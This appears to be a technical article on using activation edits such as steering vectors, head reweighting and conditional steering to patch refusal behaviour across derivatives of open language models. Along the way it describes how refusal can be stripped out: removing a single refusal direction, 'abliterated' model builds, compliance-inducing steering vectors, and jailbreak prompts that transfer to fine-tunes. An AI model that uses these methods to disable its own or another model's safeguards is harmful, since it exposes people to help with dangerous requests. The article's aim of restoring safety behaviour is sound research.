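# Activation edits as portable patches: fixing a language model's derivatives without retraining them

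## What an activation edit is, and how models descend from one another

An activation edit is a change to the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text, made to alter how the model behaves. The simplest kind adds a fixed list of numbers at one point in the network each time the model runs, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers have used edits of this kind to make models more truthful, less sycophantic, or more likely to refuse harmful requests. The edit fits in a small file, so its author can send it to other people. Many of the models in use are modified copies of a few popular ones. If the maker of a popular model finds a fault in it, could they work out one activation edit and distribute it to fix all the copies, as a software company distributes a patch?

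### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, a head might carry a person's name forward to a pronoun that refers to that person. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as its input. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

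Alibaba's Qwen team lists 36 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, and 8.2 billion parameters for its mid-sized model Qwen3-8B. The parameters, or weights, are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. At any given layer and token, the model's residual stream holds a list of 4,096 numbers, called an activation. The model computes new activations for every token it reads or writes, so someone can change them without changing the weights.

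### Behaviours as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers also describes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation lies along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode many concepts as directions, so moving an activation along the right direction strengthens or weakens a concept. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including directions reported for sentiment, the language of a text, truthfulness and political ideology.

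The hypothesis is an approximation, and Ostermann and colleagues rely only on the weaker claim that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for edits to work. Another important complication for anyone hoping to ship a fix is that models pack many concepts into the same space. The concepts' directions overlap, so a push along one can shift the others too.

Activation edits predate chatbots. By 2017, researchers working on image generators had found that moving along a direction in a model's internal space changed a facial expression. That year, Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a text model, and fixing its value made the output favourable or hostile. In 2023, Turner and colleagues brought the method to modern language models with activation addition. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from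 the other, and added the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it wrote. Rimsky and colleagues soon followed with contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences over many pairs of examples so that the vector depends less on the wording of any one prompt. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

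That last result is the most relevant to the idea of a shared fix, because refusal is the sort of behaviour a developer might want to restore in somebody else's copy of a model. So far, people have used it more to remove refusal. Hugging Face's *Models* page, the public listing of the largest site for sharing models, includes an "abliterated" build of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. By convention, the word means that the model's maker has removed the refusal direction from its weights.

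Steering vectors are one form of activation edit. Another is component reweighting, which multiplies the output of chosen attention heads or feed-forward parts by a fixed factor. A factor of zero switches a head off. Either form can be applied in two ways. In a runtime edit, the serving software (the program that runs the model for its users) applies the change on every pass through the network. In an embedded edit, someone writes the change permanently into the weights, as with the abliterated build. From here on, a patch means an activation edit together with the settings another person needs to apply it: the layer, the components, and the strength, which is the number that scales the edit. For Qwen3-8B, a steering vector at ordinary 16-bit precision takes up about 8 kilobytes, while the model takes up about 16 gigabytes.

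### How one model becomes many

The source model is the model on which a patch is developed, and a derivative is a model made from it. Methods of making derivatives vary widely in how much of the source model they preserve.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Instruction tuning does this to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, and domain fine-tuning does it to improve the model in a field such as medicine or law. All the weights may change, but the number of layers and the width of the residual stream stay the same. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that uses fewer computing resources, also leaves both unchanged. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them, stored as the product of two thin matrices. The maker can publish that correction separately, as an adapter, or add it to the weights.

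Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines. It also preserves layer count and width, but it can make the model's computations much less accurate. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, offers a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that is 89% smaller than the original and agrees with it on the most likely next token about 72% of the time. A patch made for the original would fit this copy, but one would want to test it before assuming that it behaves the same way.

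Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Averaging models of the same shape produces a model of that shape. Some merges instead stack blocks of layers from different models. This changes the layer count, and layer 20 of the merge may be layer 12 of one of its parents. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student keeps its own layer count and width, which may differ from the teacher's, and it may never have shared any weights with the teacher. For a patch, the relevant ancestor of a distilled model is usually the student as it was before distillation.

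A model produced by one of these operations can itself be modified again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to draw family trees. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model: 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. The other 128 all descend from just two of those fine-tunes, so a patch from IBM would mostly be applied to models at least two steps removed from the one IBM had tested. These distant derivatives matter less when measured by use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) finds that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them.

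These records are imprecise and incomplete. Makers declare a model's parent in a tag, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the tag for fine-tuning covers full fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Quantised models can be listed as fine-tunes too. The family tree on the page for hipfire's quantised copy of Qwen3-8B does this (hipfire is a project that compresses models for AMD graphics cards). About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no model card, the document in which makers normally explain what they did.

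### How many derivatives there are

Qwen has the largest family of derivatives. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models on its site and 82,506 of Google's. Its report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number of new Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day. By the end of November the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告* (2026)). The hipfire page listed 1,966 direct fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B alone.

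All of these figures depend on what one counts. TNW pointed out in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's August figure. Hugging Face's download figures and counts of its public pages both miss private deployments and models on other platforms, including Alibaba's own. The definition makes a large difference even within the site. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag was included.

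Most of these models are rarely downloaded. Of the 2.96 million public models on the site this summer, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported (华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*). That 1.5% is roughly 44,000 models of every kind. In *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Interconnects found that derivatives with more than five downloads were increasingly concentrated on the models of five organisations: Qwen, Meta (the maker of Llama), Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. A provider could therefore protect most users of public models without reaching every copy, and patches for a handful of model families would cover much of this use. The widely used models would still be a very large number to retrain one at a time.

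### Inherited faults and the cost of retraining

A derivative starts from the weights of its source, and its maker usually changes them for a narrow purpose. Training on radiology reports, for example, puts little pressure on how a model handles a dangerous request presented as fiction, so a weakness there may well survive. Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour as closely as possible, including its faults. *One Leak Away* (2025) provides some direct evidence of inheritance. Prompts built to get round the refusals of a pretrained model also worked on models fine-tuned from it, and worked better than prompts built on unrelated models. This evidence covers only one type of weakness. Other faults may fade under fine-tuning, which can also introduce new ones.

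If the provider retrains the source model and publishes a new version, the copies people have already made remain unfixed. Each maker of a derivative would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version or train the fault out of their existing model, and anyone who had compressed or merged that derivative would then have to do so again with the corrected one. Ostermann and colleagues note that full fine-tuning takes substantial computing power for models the size of Llama 3 (8 to 70 billion parameters) or DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), and that it risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. LoRA and similar methods need much less computing power, but they still require training data, a training pipeline and some tuning of the settings.

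Many of the people who make derivatives have none of this available. Developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 39% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and many of them specialise in compressing and adapting other people's models. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Many derivatives probably stay in use after their makers have moved on.

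The provider is the organisation that released the original model, the modifier made the derivative, and the deployer runs a model for users. One organisation can fill more than one role. For example, a bank that fine-tunes Qwen for its own help desk is both modifier and deployer. Whatever their legal duties, the three differ in what they can do about a fault. The provider knows the original model best but has no access to a derivative that a bank runs on its own servers. The deployer can switch on a runtime edit quickly but may not know how to derive one.

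### What a patch has to do

A software company ships a patch for a particular version of a program, and every copy of that version is identical. If the patch works on the company's own machines, it will probably work on the customer's. No two derivatives of a language model have exactly the same weights, so a patch for models has to be tested on each recipient, meaning each model that receives it.

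An activation edit has to fit the model that receives it. A vector of 4,096 numbers cannot be added to a residual stream that is 5,120 wide, and an instruction to halve the output of a certain head is useless if the recipient has a different head in that position. A matching shape is necessary but not enough. If two models have the same layer count and width but were trained separately from different random starting points, a vector from one can be added to the other without an error message, but there is no reason to expect it to do anything sensible.

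The patch also has to fix the fault in the recipient and leave its other abilities alone. Ostermann and colleagues call the second requirement specificity. A patch that restores a medical model's refusal of harmful requests lacks specificity if it also makes the model refuse ordinary questions about drug doses.

Finally, the fix has to stay in place. Ostermann and colleagues list reversibility among the main attractions of activation edits, since a developer can switch off a runtime edit at once with no lasting effect on the model. This is convenient for experiments, but it also means that a deployer can lose a safety fix by moving to different serving software. An edit embedded in the weights is copied along with them, but the next round of fine-tuning may weaken or remove it.

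Whether a patch fixes the fault in a recipient depends on three separate questions, and an experiment can answer one without answering the others. Suppose a developer derives a refusal direction on Qwen3-8B and wants to use it on a medical fine-tune of that model. The first question is whether the direction carries over, meaning that harmful and harmless requests still separate along it inside the fine-tune. The second is whether the layer and strength carry over. Even if the direction is intact, the fine-tune may need a stronger edit or an edit at a later layer, and too strong an edit turns the text to nonsense. The third is whether the behaviour changes. Fine-tuning may have altered what the later layers do with the signal, so that the activations move as intended but the model still answers the request. The behaviour can also change for the wrong reason, since a large enough disturbance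 in almost any direction will stop a model from giving useful instructions for anything. Finding that the two models' refusal directions are nearly parallel is therefore encouraging, but it does not show whether the medical model will now refuse a request that it used to answer.

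## Choosing the form of the patch

A developer who has found a refusal direction in Qwen3-8B must choose how the patch uses it. The patch could move every activation a fixed distance along the direction, scale the activation's existing component along it, or set that component to a chosen value. The developer can tune all three to give the same average result on the source model, but the same settings will usually give three different results on a derivative.

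### Adding, scaling and setting

Write h for the activation at the edited layer, d for the direction, and d·h for the activation's component along d. The simplest edit adds a vector:

h′ = h + a·d

The number a is the strength. Every activation moves by the same amount, whatever the input. Scaling instead changes the component in proportion to its current size:

h′ = h − a·d(d·h)

Setting a = 1 removes the activation's component along d, as in the abliterated builds. Setting a = 0.5 halves the component, and a = −0.5 increases it to one and a half times its size. The part of the activation perpendicular to d doesn't change. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that scaling up cannot produce a behaviour whose component starts at zero, but adding a vector can.

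The remaining option is to set the component to a fixed value c:

h′ = h + (c − d·h)·d

Radford and colleagues did this to their sentiment neuron in 2017. Removal is the special case c = 0.

Suppose a behaviour's component averages 4 in the source model and 3 in a derivative, and the developer has found that the source model behaves well at 6.

| Edit | Source model | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
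| Add 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Set to 6 | 6 | 6 |

Setting the component to 6 may be wrong for the derivative, even though setting looks like the most portable choice. If the derivative's later layers still respond to the component exactly as the source model's do, 6 is the right level, and only setting reaches it. But fine-tuning might have shrunk the whole scale by a quarter, with the later layers adapting to match. The equivalent of 6 is then 4.5, which multiplying gives. Or fine-tuning might have lowered the baseline by 1, again with the later layers adapting, in which case adding 2 is correct. We can't tell from the averages alone which of these happened.

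Averages also hide the differences between inputs, which matter a great deal for refusal. Suppose a component averages 3 in the derivative, with harmless requests at 1 and harmful ones at 5, in equal numbers. Adding 2 gives 3 and 7, so the gap stays at 4. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 and 7.5, which widens the gap to 6. Setting every value to 6 removes the gap, so later layers can no longer use the component to tell the two kinds of request apart. If 6 is enough to trigger refusal, the model refuses everything. Setting therefore suits a behaviour that should be equally strong (or absent) on every input. Multiplying suits a signal that still separates the inputs but has become too weak, and does nothing if fine-tuning has removed the signal entirely.

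A careful developer would include the source model's averages in the patch file along with the strength. Whoever applies the patch can then measure the recipient model's averages and adjust the edit. For example, moving an average from 3 to 6 requires adding 3 or multiplying by 2. The extra numbers take up almost no space. Each of these edits needs one direction, which takes about 8 kilobytes for Qwen3-8B, or roughly 300 kilobytes if the patch has a separate direction for each of the 36 layers.

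### Writing the edit into the weights

Applying any of these formulas at runtime requires a hook, which is code in the serving software that intercepts the activation partway through the network and changes it. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object in *C-ΔΘ* that hooks add computation and complexity to every generation. The edit itself adds very little arithmetic. Scaling one component at all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B adds about 600,000 operations per token to the model's roughly 16 billion. The complexity is a more serious problem, because a deployer whose software has no hooks cannot apply a runtime edit.

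Scaling has an embedded form that needs no hook. Three kinds of matrix write to the residual stream: the token embedding matrix at the start, the output matrix of the attention heads in each layer, and the last matrix of each feed-forward block. Let W be one of these and z its input, so that it writes Wz to the stream. Removing the component along d from that output gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − d dᵀW)z

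where dᵀ is d written as a row. Replacing W with W′ = W − d dᵀW therefore has the same effect as editing the output each time. The residual stream is the sum of these outputs, so if none of them has a component along d, the stream has none either. For partial removal, the formula becomes W′ = W − a·d dᵀW. The derivation assumes that W's output goes straight into the stream. Some architectures normalise it first, and for those the formula needs adapting.

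Full removal gives the same result whether the edit is embedded or runs at every layer, but at other strengths the results can differ greatly. A runtime edit that scales the stream after every layer also rescales what earlier layers contributed. In a 36-layer model, a 10% boost per layer multiplies layer 1's contribution by about 31, while the embedded version boosts each contribution once, by 10%. A strength tuned for one version should not be used in the other unless the runtime edit acts on each component's output separately. The embedded version can also be too strong. When Glass and colleagues doubled a brevity direction in every layer, the models produced degenerate text, so they searched for a separate, lower strength for each layer.

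Sending the direction d is better than sending the finished weight change, d dᵀW, because the finished change is computed from the source model's weights, W. Subtracting it from a derivative leaves whatever fine-tuning added along d. A recipient who has d can compute the change from their own weights and remove the component along d completely.

Writing the edit into the weights makes it harder to undo. Full removal erases dᵀW from the edited weights W′, so restoring it requires a saved copy. Partial removal only shrinks dᵀW, so anyone who knows d and a can scale it back up, apart from rounding errors.

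A patch that adds a constant vector can be stored in a layer's bias, a vector that the layer adds to its matrix's output. If the output is Wz + b, setting b = a·d adds the steering vector on every pass without a hook. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of weight matrices, because a matrix maps a zero input to zero and so cannot output the same nonzero vector for every input. The claim is too strong if "weights" means everything in the model file.

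But Llama and Qwen3 models have no biases at these points, so someone has to add one, and the serving software has to support the altered architecture. A bias also acts on every token, while contrastive activation addition normally adds its vector only to tokens after the user's prompt. Setting a component to a fixed value combines both techniques, by removing the component from every matrix that writes to the stream and then adding a bias of c·d.

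### Edits that act only on some inputs

All the edits so far apply to every request, so an edit that adds refusal can also make the model refuse many harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave usable help with a harmful request. To test a repair, it pairs each request with 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Half of the neighbours copy the structure of the original request and half reuse its alarming words. On Gemma-3-4B, adding a refusal vector on every request raised refusal of the harmful prompts from 18% to 87%, but it also cut the share of harmless neighbours that the model was willing to answer from 99% to 28%.

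Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, puts a switch in front of the vector:

h′ = h + f·a·v

Here v is the steering vector, and f is a switch that is either 1 or 0. Its value depends on a condition vector c, which represents a type of input such as harmful requests. CAST projects the activation h onto c and takes the cosine similarity between h and its projection. This equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c, so it measures how much of h lies along c, regardless of sign. (In practice Lee and colleagues apply a squashing function, tanh, to the projection first.) If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, f is 1, and the software adds v on every later pass for that response. A search over layers, thresholds and sides (above or below)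 finds the rule that best separates the training examples. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tune of Llama 3, the rule was to steer whenever the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

With this rule, Hermes 2 Pro's refusal of harmful prompts rose from 19% to 83%, while its refusal of harmless ones rose only from 1% to 2.4%. Several conditions can share one steering vector, so that the model refuses if a request looks like either hate speech or legal advice, for example. For a model as wide as Qwen3-8B, a patch that steers six layers and checks the condition at one needs seven vectors, which take up less than 60 kilobytes. But CAST needs a hook, because its all-or-nothing switch is not a linear operation and can't be folded into the existing matrices the way a projection can.

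The harmless prompts in that test were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. CAST did worse on PatchBench, where the harmless neighbours are much closer to the harmful prompts. With CAST, Gemma-3-4B refused 59% of the harmful prompts and answered 77% of the harmless ones. With AdaSteer, which varies the strength according to how harmful the request appears, it refused 88% and answered 87%. No method did well on Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of harmless neighbours answered ranged from 48% with the unconditional vector to 74% with AlphaSteer, another selective method. General benchmarks can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than a tenth of a point, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbours answered by 26 points.

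Kasliwal and colleagues also found that CAST's switch could fail in both directions. On crime-related prompts with Llama-3.2-1B, CAST refused 65% of harmful requests and 49% of harmless ones, exactly the same rates as the unconditional vector, as if the switch were always on. On sexual content with Llama-3.2-3B, it refused only 10% of harmful requests. This is worrying for a portable patch because a threshold such as 0.048 depends on the exact activations of one model. A small shift in a derivative's activations could leave the switch stuck on or off even if the steering vector still works.

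### Turning attention heads up and down

Component reweighting needs no direction. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns one number, β, for each attention head and multiplies the head's output by (1 + β). A β of zero leaves the head unchanged, and a β of −1 switches it off. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so the patch is 1,152 numbers, or a little over 2 kilobytes. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same model has 479,232 numbers.

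These factors are easy to build into the model's weights. Each head has its own block of the attention output matrix, and multiplying that block by (1 + β) gives the same result as multiplying the head's output. The edited model runs at its original speed, and dividing the block by the same factor restores the original weights unless β is −1.

Learning so few numbers helps when data are scarce. Averaged over four models and six datasets, reweighting reached 75.0% accuracy with ten training examples, against 71.2% for the best LoRA-style alternative. By 100 examples, LoRA had caught up. But all six datasets are text classification tasks, including sentiment, phishing links and jailbreak detection. They do not test whether reweighting can fix safety behavior such as refusal, because a model that labels a jailbreak correctly may still answer it.

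A scaling factor is also less precise than a direction, because it scales everything that a head writes, including signals unrelated to the fault. And because it multiplies the head's output, it gives a smaller boost to a head that fine-tuning has made weaker in the derivative, as in the worked example.

An earlier kind of reweighting acts only at the end of the network. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, used the fact that the residual stream is a sum to split the model's output exactly into contributions from each head and feed-forward block. The scores for the possible next tokens, before the model turns them into probabilities, are

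scores = Σⱼ wⱼ(U·Cⱼ)

where Cⱼ is what component j wrote, after the final normalisation, and U is the matrix that converts activations into token scores. In the unmodified model every weight wⱼ is 1. Chang and colleagues learned better weights from 24 labelled examples, in under a minute on a single processor. Accuracy on eight classification tasks with Llama-2-7B rose by an average of 6 points over putting the same examples in the prompt.

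Keng and Sun (2026) apply the method to a general Llama model and a medical version of it in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, and note that it captures only direct contributions to the output. A head also affects the output indirectly, by changing what later layers read. Attention head reweighting accounts for these indirect effects during training because its factors act inside the network. Chang and colleagues' weights do not act inside the network, so copying them into the attention matrices would change later layers in ways that training did not account for. Their method is more useful for finding which components matter with little compute than for packaging a fix.

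### Alternatives to an activation edit

A developer can also make a small, shareable fix by putting a learned prefix in front of the user's text instead of editing activations directly, as Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) do in *Patching LLMs Like Software*. Their prefix consists of 50 "virtual tokens", vectors that take the place of word embeddings but do not correspond to any words. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix contains about 200,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameters, and takes up around 400 kilobytes. Training uses a safer reference model but needs only its text output. It first adjusts the prefix so that the faulty model imitates the reference model's answers, then so that it prefers those answers to its own.

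On Llama-2-7B the prefix reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA adapter 200 times its size. The prefix added 2.5% overhead when running the model and the adapter added 24%, though merging the adapter into the weights would remove its overhead. Prefixes are also hard to combine. Averaging one for toxicity with one for gender bias left the toxic rate at 100%, the same as with no patch. Training a single prefix on both problems in turn lowered the rate to 58%, still well above the 43% that the toxicity prefix achieved alone. The prefix is a good choice when no single direction captures the fault, a safer model is available to imitate, and the serving software accepts embeddings but has no hooks. A provider who expects to fix one fault after another would soon have to retrain the prefix.

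Weight-difference patches change the weights directly, so they need no hook. Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model to refuse and another to comply, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. They restrict the changes to the feed-forward channels that seem most responsible for refusal, which hold under 5% of all parameters, so the patch for an 8-billion-parameter model could take up to 800 megabytes. The patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 84% of harmful crime-related requests and 3% of harmless ones, about the same as CAST when CAST's switch works.

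In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) designed a weight patch to be added to other people's fine-tunes. They alternate between two steps. First they fine-tune the source model a little further on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, imitating what a customer might do. Then they freeze it and train a LoRA adapter to restore refusals without harming ordinary tasks. The adapter is therefore trained to repair a series of increasingly damaged models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it contains about 168 million parameters, or 336 megabytes. Training took about 21 minutes, and adding the adapter to a fine-tuned model took 0.41 seconds.

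The patched models gave safe responses to at least 94% of harmful requests in all twelve tests, and their accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models'. When Li and colleagues trained the adapter on the source model alone, the safety rate was only 16%, compared with 10% without a patch. Developers usually derive activation edits on the source model alone too. A single direction might carry over better than millions of trained weights, but this result is a good reason not to assume it will. The tests of TRACE covered only two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and did not measure refusal of borderline requests. TRACE also assumes that the provider hosts the fine-tuned models and never releases their weights. For a provider in that position, whose customers may fine-tune heavily on harmful data, it is a stronger option than any activation edit described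 here.

Activation edits work with signals that a model already has. If the fix requires new knowledge or a new belief, a vector is unlikely to provide it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, teach a model new beliefs by training on synthetic documents, and use a method called grafting to pass them between checkpoints (saved versions of a model). They train the adapter on the raw pre-trained model, then add its weight change, Δ, to the finished assistant:

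θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

This might work because the right-hand side is the sum of the pre-trained model, the new belief, and all the later training that turned the model into an assistant, so nobody has to repeat that training.

Training the assistant directly on the same documents tends to make it worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. After such training, Qwen3-14B gave a 53% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from *Blade Runner*, was real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% in the unmodified model. But the new behaviour can be weaker with grafting. On a scale of how strongly Llama-3.3-70B showed the intended traits, the unmodified model scored 27, the grafted model 43 and the directly trained model 75. One adapter also worked at successive stages of an assistant's training, and the method worked on a model with 284 billion parameters.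 Grafting makes sense for a provider that releases several assistants from one pre-trained model and wants to teach them all the same thing. However, these experiments installed beliefs and traits and did not attempt to repair refusals.

### Which form to ship

The sizes below are for models of about 8 billion parameters with activations of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16-bit precision.

| Form | File size | Running cost | How to undo it |
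|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | 8 KB per layer | Negligible with a hook; none of note as a bias | Switch off, or delete the bias |
| Scale or remove a component | 8 KB per direction | Negligible with a hook; none if embedded | Switch off; full removal from the weights needs a saved copy |
| Set a component | 8 KB per direction | Negligible with a hook; none of note if embedded | As for removal |
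| CAST | Under 60 KB for seven vectors | A similarity check and an addition; needs a hook | Switch off |
| Reweight heads | About 2 KB | None if embedded | Divide by 1 + β, unless β = −1 |
| Input prefix | About 400 KB | 2.5% measured on Llama-2-7B | Leave out the prefix |
| Rank-64 weight patch | 336 MB | None once merged | Subtract the patch |

Whether the deployer's software has hooks matters more than file size, which should rarely decide the choice because any of these files is small next to the 16-gigabyte model. If the software has hooks, Glass and colleagues recommend a runtime edit, because someone can recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning can reverse the effect of an embedded edit. For refusal, the evidence from PatchBench favours a selective edit over a plain vector, provided somebody checks the switch on each recipient. If there are no hooks,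 embedding a scaled direction is the simplest option for a signal that is still present but too weak or too strong.

Adding, scaling and setting all use the same direction, so the developer can distribute one 8-kilobyte vector, together with the source model's averages on harmful and harmless requests, and let recipients try all three.

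## Deriving the patch on the source model and finding its side effects

To derive a patch, a developer runs the source model on two sets of text that differ in the behaviour of interest and compares the activations. The arithmetic takes minutes, but it takes longer to choose where and how strongly to apply the patch and to find out what else it changes.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

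*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) works through an example with short-sightedness, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. The developer makes two copies, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with that of the patient answer. The developer then runs the model on both and records the activation at one layer, at the token that holds the letter. The copies are identical up to that letter, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the topic, the wording and the format. The difference between the letters themselves remains, so the impatient answer should be A in half of the prompts and B in the rest.

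Averaging over N pairs gives the steering vector:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the two activations for pair i, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the two sets. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the texts don't have to come in pairs, and for refusal they usually don't. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, follow Arditi's method of contrasting harmful instructions with harmless ones and recording the activation at the last token of each. But harmful and harmless instructions also differ in subject and vocabulary, and without matched pairs those differences don't cancel out. A developer can reduce the problem by including requests with alarming words in the harmless set, such as a question about killing a computer process.

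Dividing v by its length gives the direction d. Many researchers multiply v itself by the strength, so that a strength of 1 moves the activation by the full difference between the two averages. The developer should record in the patch file whether the strength multiplies d or v.

About 150 pairs are usually enough. For 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Braun compared vectors from small random samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are somewhat inflated because the small samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs. A stable vector can also capture something other than the intended behaviour, such as a difference in vocabulary.

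### Choosing the layer and the token position

Each combination of layer and recording position gives a different candidate vector. The developer compares the candidates on prompts that weren't used to compute them. Li and colleagues try every layer at strengths of −1, 0 and +1 and keep the layers where the behaviour responds strongly. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes a similar search, which first scans coarsely for the most responsive layer and then tests finely spaced strengths there. The researchers discard any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks.

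The setting that produces the strongest response is a poor choice if it also does damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé wanted models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They computed vectors from 256 training examples, then used 100 validation examples to choose the position and strength that maximized the share of these harmless requests the model answered minus the share of harmful requests it answered. A developer who wants more refusal can use the same score, because it rises when the model answers more of the harmless requests or fewer of the harmful ones.

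Middle layers often work best, but the effect can depend heavily on exactly which layers are edited. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that editing layers 22 to 25 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.5-27B had the strongest effect, while editing only layers 24 and 25 had almost none. They attribute the difference to depth, but it could equally be due to editing two layers instead of four.

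### Setting the strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model mathematically and checked the predictions on eleven real ones. They measured damage by cross-entropy, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, the damage grows with the square of the strength a:

damage ≈ c·a²

The constant c depends on the model and the vector. The analysis assumes a perfectly trained model, which already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so there is no term proportional to a. A small push in either direction therefore raises cross-entropy very little, and doubling the push quadruples the increase. The target behaviour mostly follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, rising and then levelling off. At very high strengths, the added vector is so much larger than everything else in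 the residual stream that the model gives nearly the same output whatever the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore recommend first finding the strength at which the output degenerates and ruling out everything above it. From the remaining strengths, the developer picks the most effective one that keeps the damage under a fixed limit. This may not be the most effective strength overall. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the effect peaked at a middle strength, but the researchers sometimes chose a weaker or stronger one because it did better in their checks for side effects.

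The next table gives invented numbers for a refusal patch on its source model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, and a false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request.

| Strength | Attack success rate | False refusals | Accuracy on a general test | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4% | 70.0% | 99% |
| 1 | 31% | 4% | 69.9% | 99% |
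| 2 | 18% | 5% | 69.6% | 99% |
| 3 | 9% | 7% | 69.1% | 98% |
| 4 | 5% | 15% | 68.4% | 96% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 31.0% | 6% |

If the developer will accept a loss of up to one point of accuracy and a rise of up to three points in false refusals, they should choose strength 3, which cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 9%. Strength 4 breaks both limits. Strength 8 has the best figures in both refusal columns only because the model produces nonsense, which counts neither as help with a harmful request nor as a refusal.

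An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that the trap at strength 8 occurs in practice. They varied the strength of a vector that makes Qwen3.5-27B comply with harmful requests. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. Only 4 of 313 answers were coherent at strength 5, so the zero doesn't show that the model had become safe.

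Small validation sets make the limits hard to enforce. If the 7% in the table came from 100 harmless requests, its standard error would be about 2.6 points, nearly as large as the permitted rise. With 1,000 requests, it would be about 0.8 points. The developer also needs a third set of prompts for the figures they publish, because when they try many settings, the one that scores best on the validation set will have done so partly by luck.

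### Why a vector can fail on its own model

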